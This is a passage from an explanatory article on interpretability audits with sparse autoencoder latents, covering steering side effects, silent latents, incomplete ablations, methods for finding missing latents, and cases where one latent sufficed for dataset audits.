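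Larger groups can also have side effects. On Llama's sentiment task, one selection rule raised the success rate from 38% to 60% but lowered a fluency score from 4.43 to 3.98. The mean difference had a success rate of 45% and a fluency score of 4.37.

Individual latents also differ in how hard they are to steer with. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar et al., 2026) found that the closeness of neighbouring decoder directions partly predicts the steering strength a latent needs, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. A weak result from one latent may therefore reflect the properties of that latent more than whether the model uses the concept.

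### Silent latents and incomplete ablations

A silent latent is weak evidence that a concept is absent. Suppose an auditor thinks a concept is as likely to be present as not, and monitors a latent with a recall of 0.7 and almost no false alarms. If the latent stays silent, the probability that the concept is present falls from 50% to

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+1}\approx 23\%$$

Checking more examples doesn't necessarily help, because the misses are not random. Latent 6510 would presumably fail to activate on "short" no matter how often the auditor tested it.

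Recall can also collapse when the text changes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. When they translated the prompts into French, its score fell to 0.64, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. An audit only in English would not have revealed this failure.

A dictionary can lack a good latent for a concept that matters to the model because a stronger concept is present in the same activations. At one attention head in the indirect-object task, removing information about either the name to predict or the repeated name changed GPT-2's output by a similar amount. Makelov and colleagues looked there for latents with an F1 of at least 0.5 for individual names. At the best settings, they found one for 85% of the names to predict but only 10% of the repeated names. The repeated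 names had a slightly weaker signal. When Makelov and colleagues weakened the signal for the names to predict, the dictionaries learned latents for more of the repeated names.

Ablation has a similar weakness. Ablating latent 6510 can't affect how the model spells "short", because the latent is already off. More generally, Karvonen and colleagues point out that ablation removes a concept completely only if the researcher has found every latent that carries it. Steering can change the output by pushing hard on a few important latents, even when the concept is spread over many. Successful steering with one latent is therefore poor evidence that ablating it would remove the concept.

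Two of the tests in *SAEBench* are meant to measure how well ablating a group of latents removes one concept while leaving others alone. Chanin's audit found both unreliable. With 500 latents ablated, scores fell as the autoencoder trained, as if training made it worse. So there is no reliable general figure for how much of a concept remains after researchers ablate its most obvious latents.

### Finding the missing latents

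Co-activation can help when the latents for a concept fire together. Under partial absorption, for example, the general latent still fires weakly alongside the specific one, so a low activation threshold would reveal the pair. Co-activation also helps when a hub latent fires with several narrower ones, as in the weekday cluster.

But the latents an auditor most needs to find often don't fire together. The "short" latent fires where the S latent doesn't, and the ten or more latents for name order mostly fire on different sentences. A token-level graph would have no edges between them. Counting co-activations over longer passages might connect some of them, along with many latents that merely share a topic. It may be better to count co-activations with a latent from a narrower dictionary. If that latent still covers the whole concept, it should fire with each of the specialised latents.

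If labels are available, the auditor can search the examples where the concept is present but the known latents are inactive for other latents that fire unusually often. Klotz and colleagues use essentially this method to add latents to a group. On the first-letter task it should find the "short" latent, but many absorbing latents respond to little more than one word, so a complete group could be very large.

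Every addition also brings its own mistakes. In this invented example, a concept is present on 1,000 tokens:

| Group | Correct firings | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main latent | 700 | 50 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Plus an absorbing latent | 800 | 70 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Plus a latent for a related topic | 850 | 670 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The topic latent might have a strong edge to the main latent, since the two often fire together. Including it in the group would detect 50 more instances of the concept but add 600 false alarms. Ablating it would also disturb the model on those 600 tokens, where the concept is absent. An auditor should therefore test each candidate on labelled examples, or by ablation, before adding it to the group.

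### When one latent is enough

Single latents have already worked in some cases. In an example from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of dictionaries for the Qwen models, ranking latents by activation strength was enough to find one for Chinese text. Kantamneni and colleagues also used single latents to audit datasets. In a collection that contrasts human writing with ChatGPT's, the best latent responded mainly to full stops. They then found that the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop, so a classifier could score well without learning anything about style.

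In another case, a single latent for ungrammatical text repeatedly conflicted with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Three language models, by majority vote, judged about 25% of a sample of the labels to be wrong. On those mislabelled sentences, the single latent was more accurate than a probe on 128 latents, which beat logistic regression on the raw activations. Both probes had learned from the faulty labels and could fit the errors much more easily than a single latent could.

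Both audits needed only a lead that the researchers could check in the data, so it didn't matter how many cases the latent missed. Missed cases are critical when an audit is meant to establish that a concept is absent. Neither dataset required the single latent, since ordinary logistic regression led the researchers to the same punctuation pattern and many of the same mislabelled sentences.
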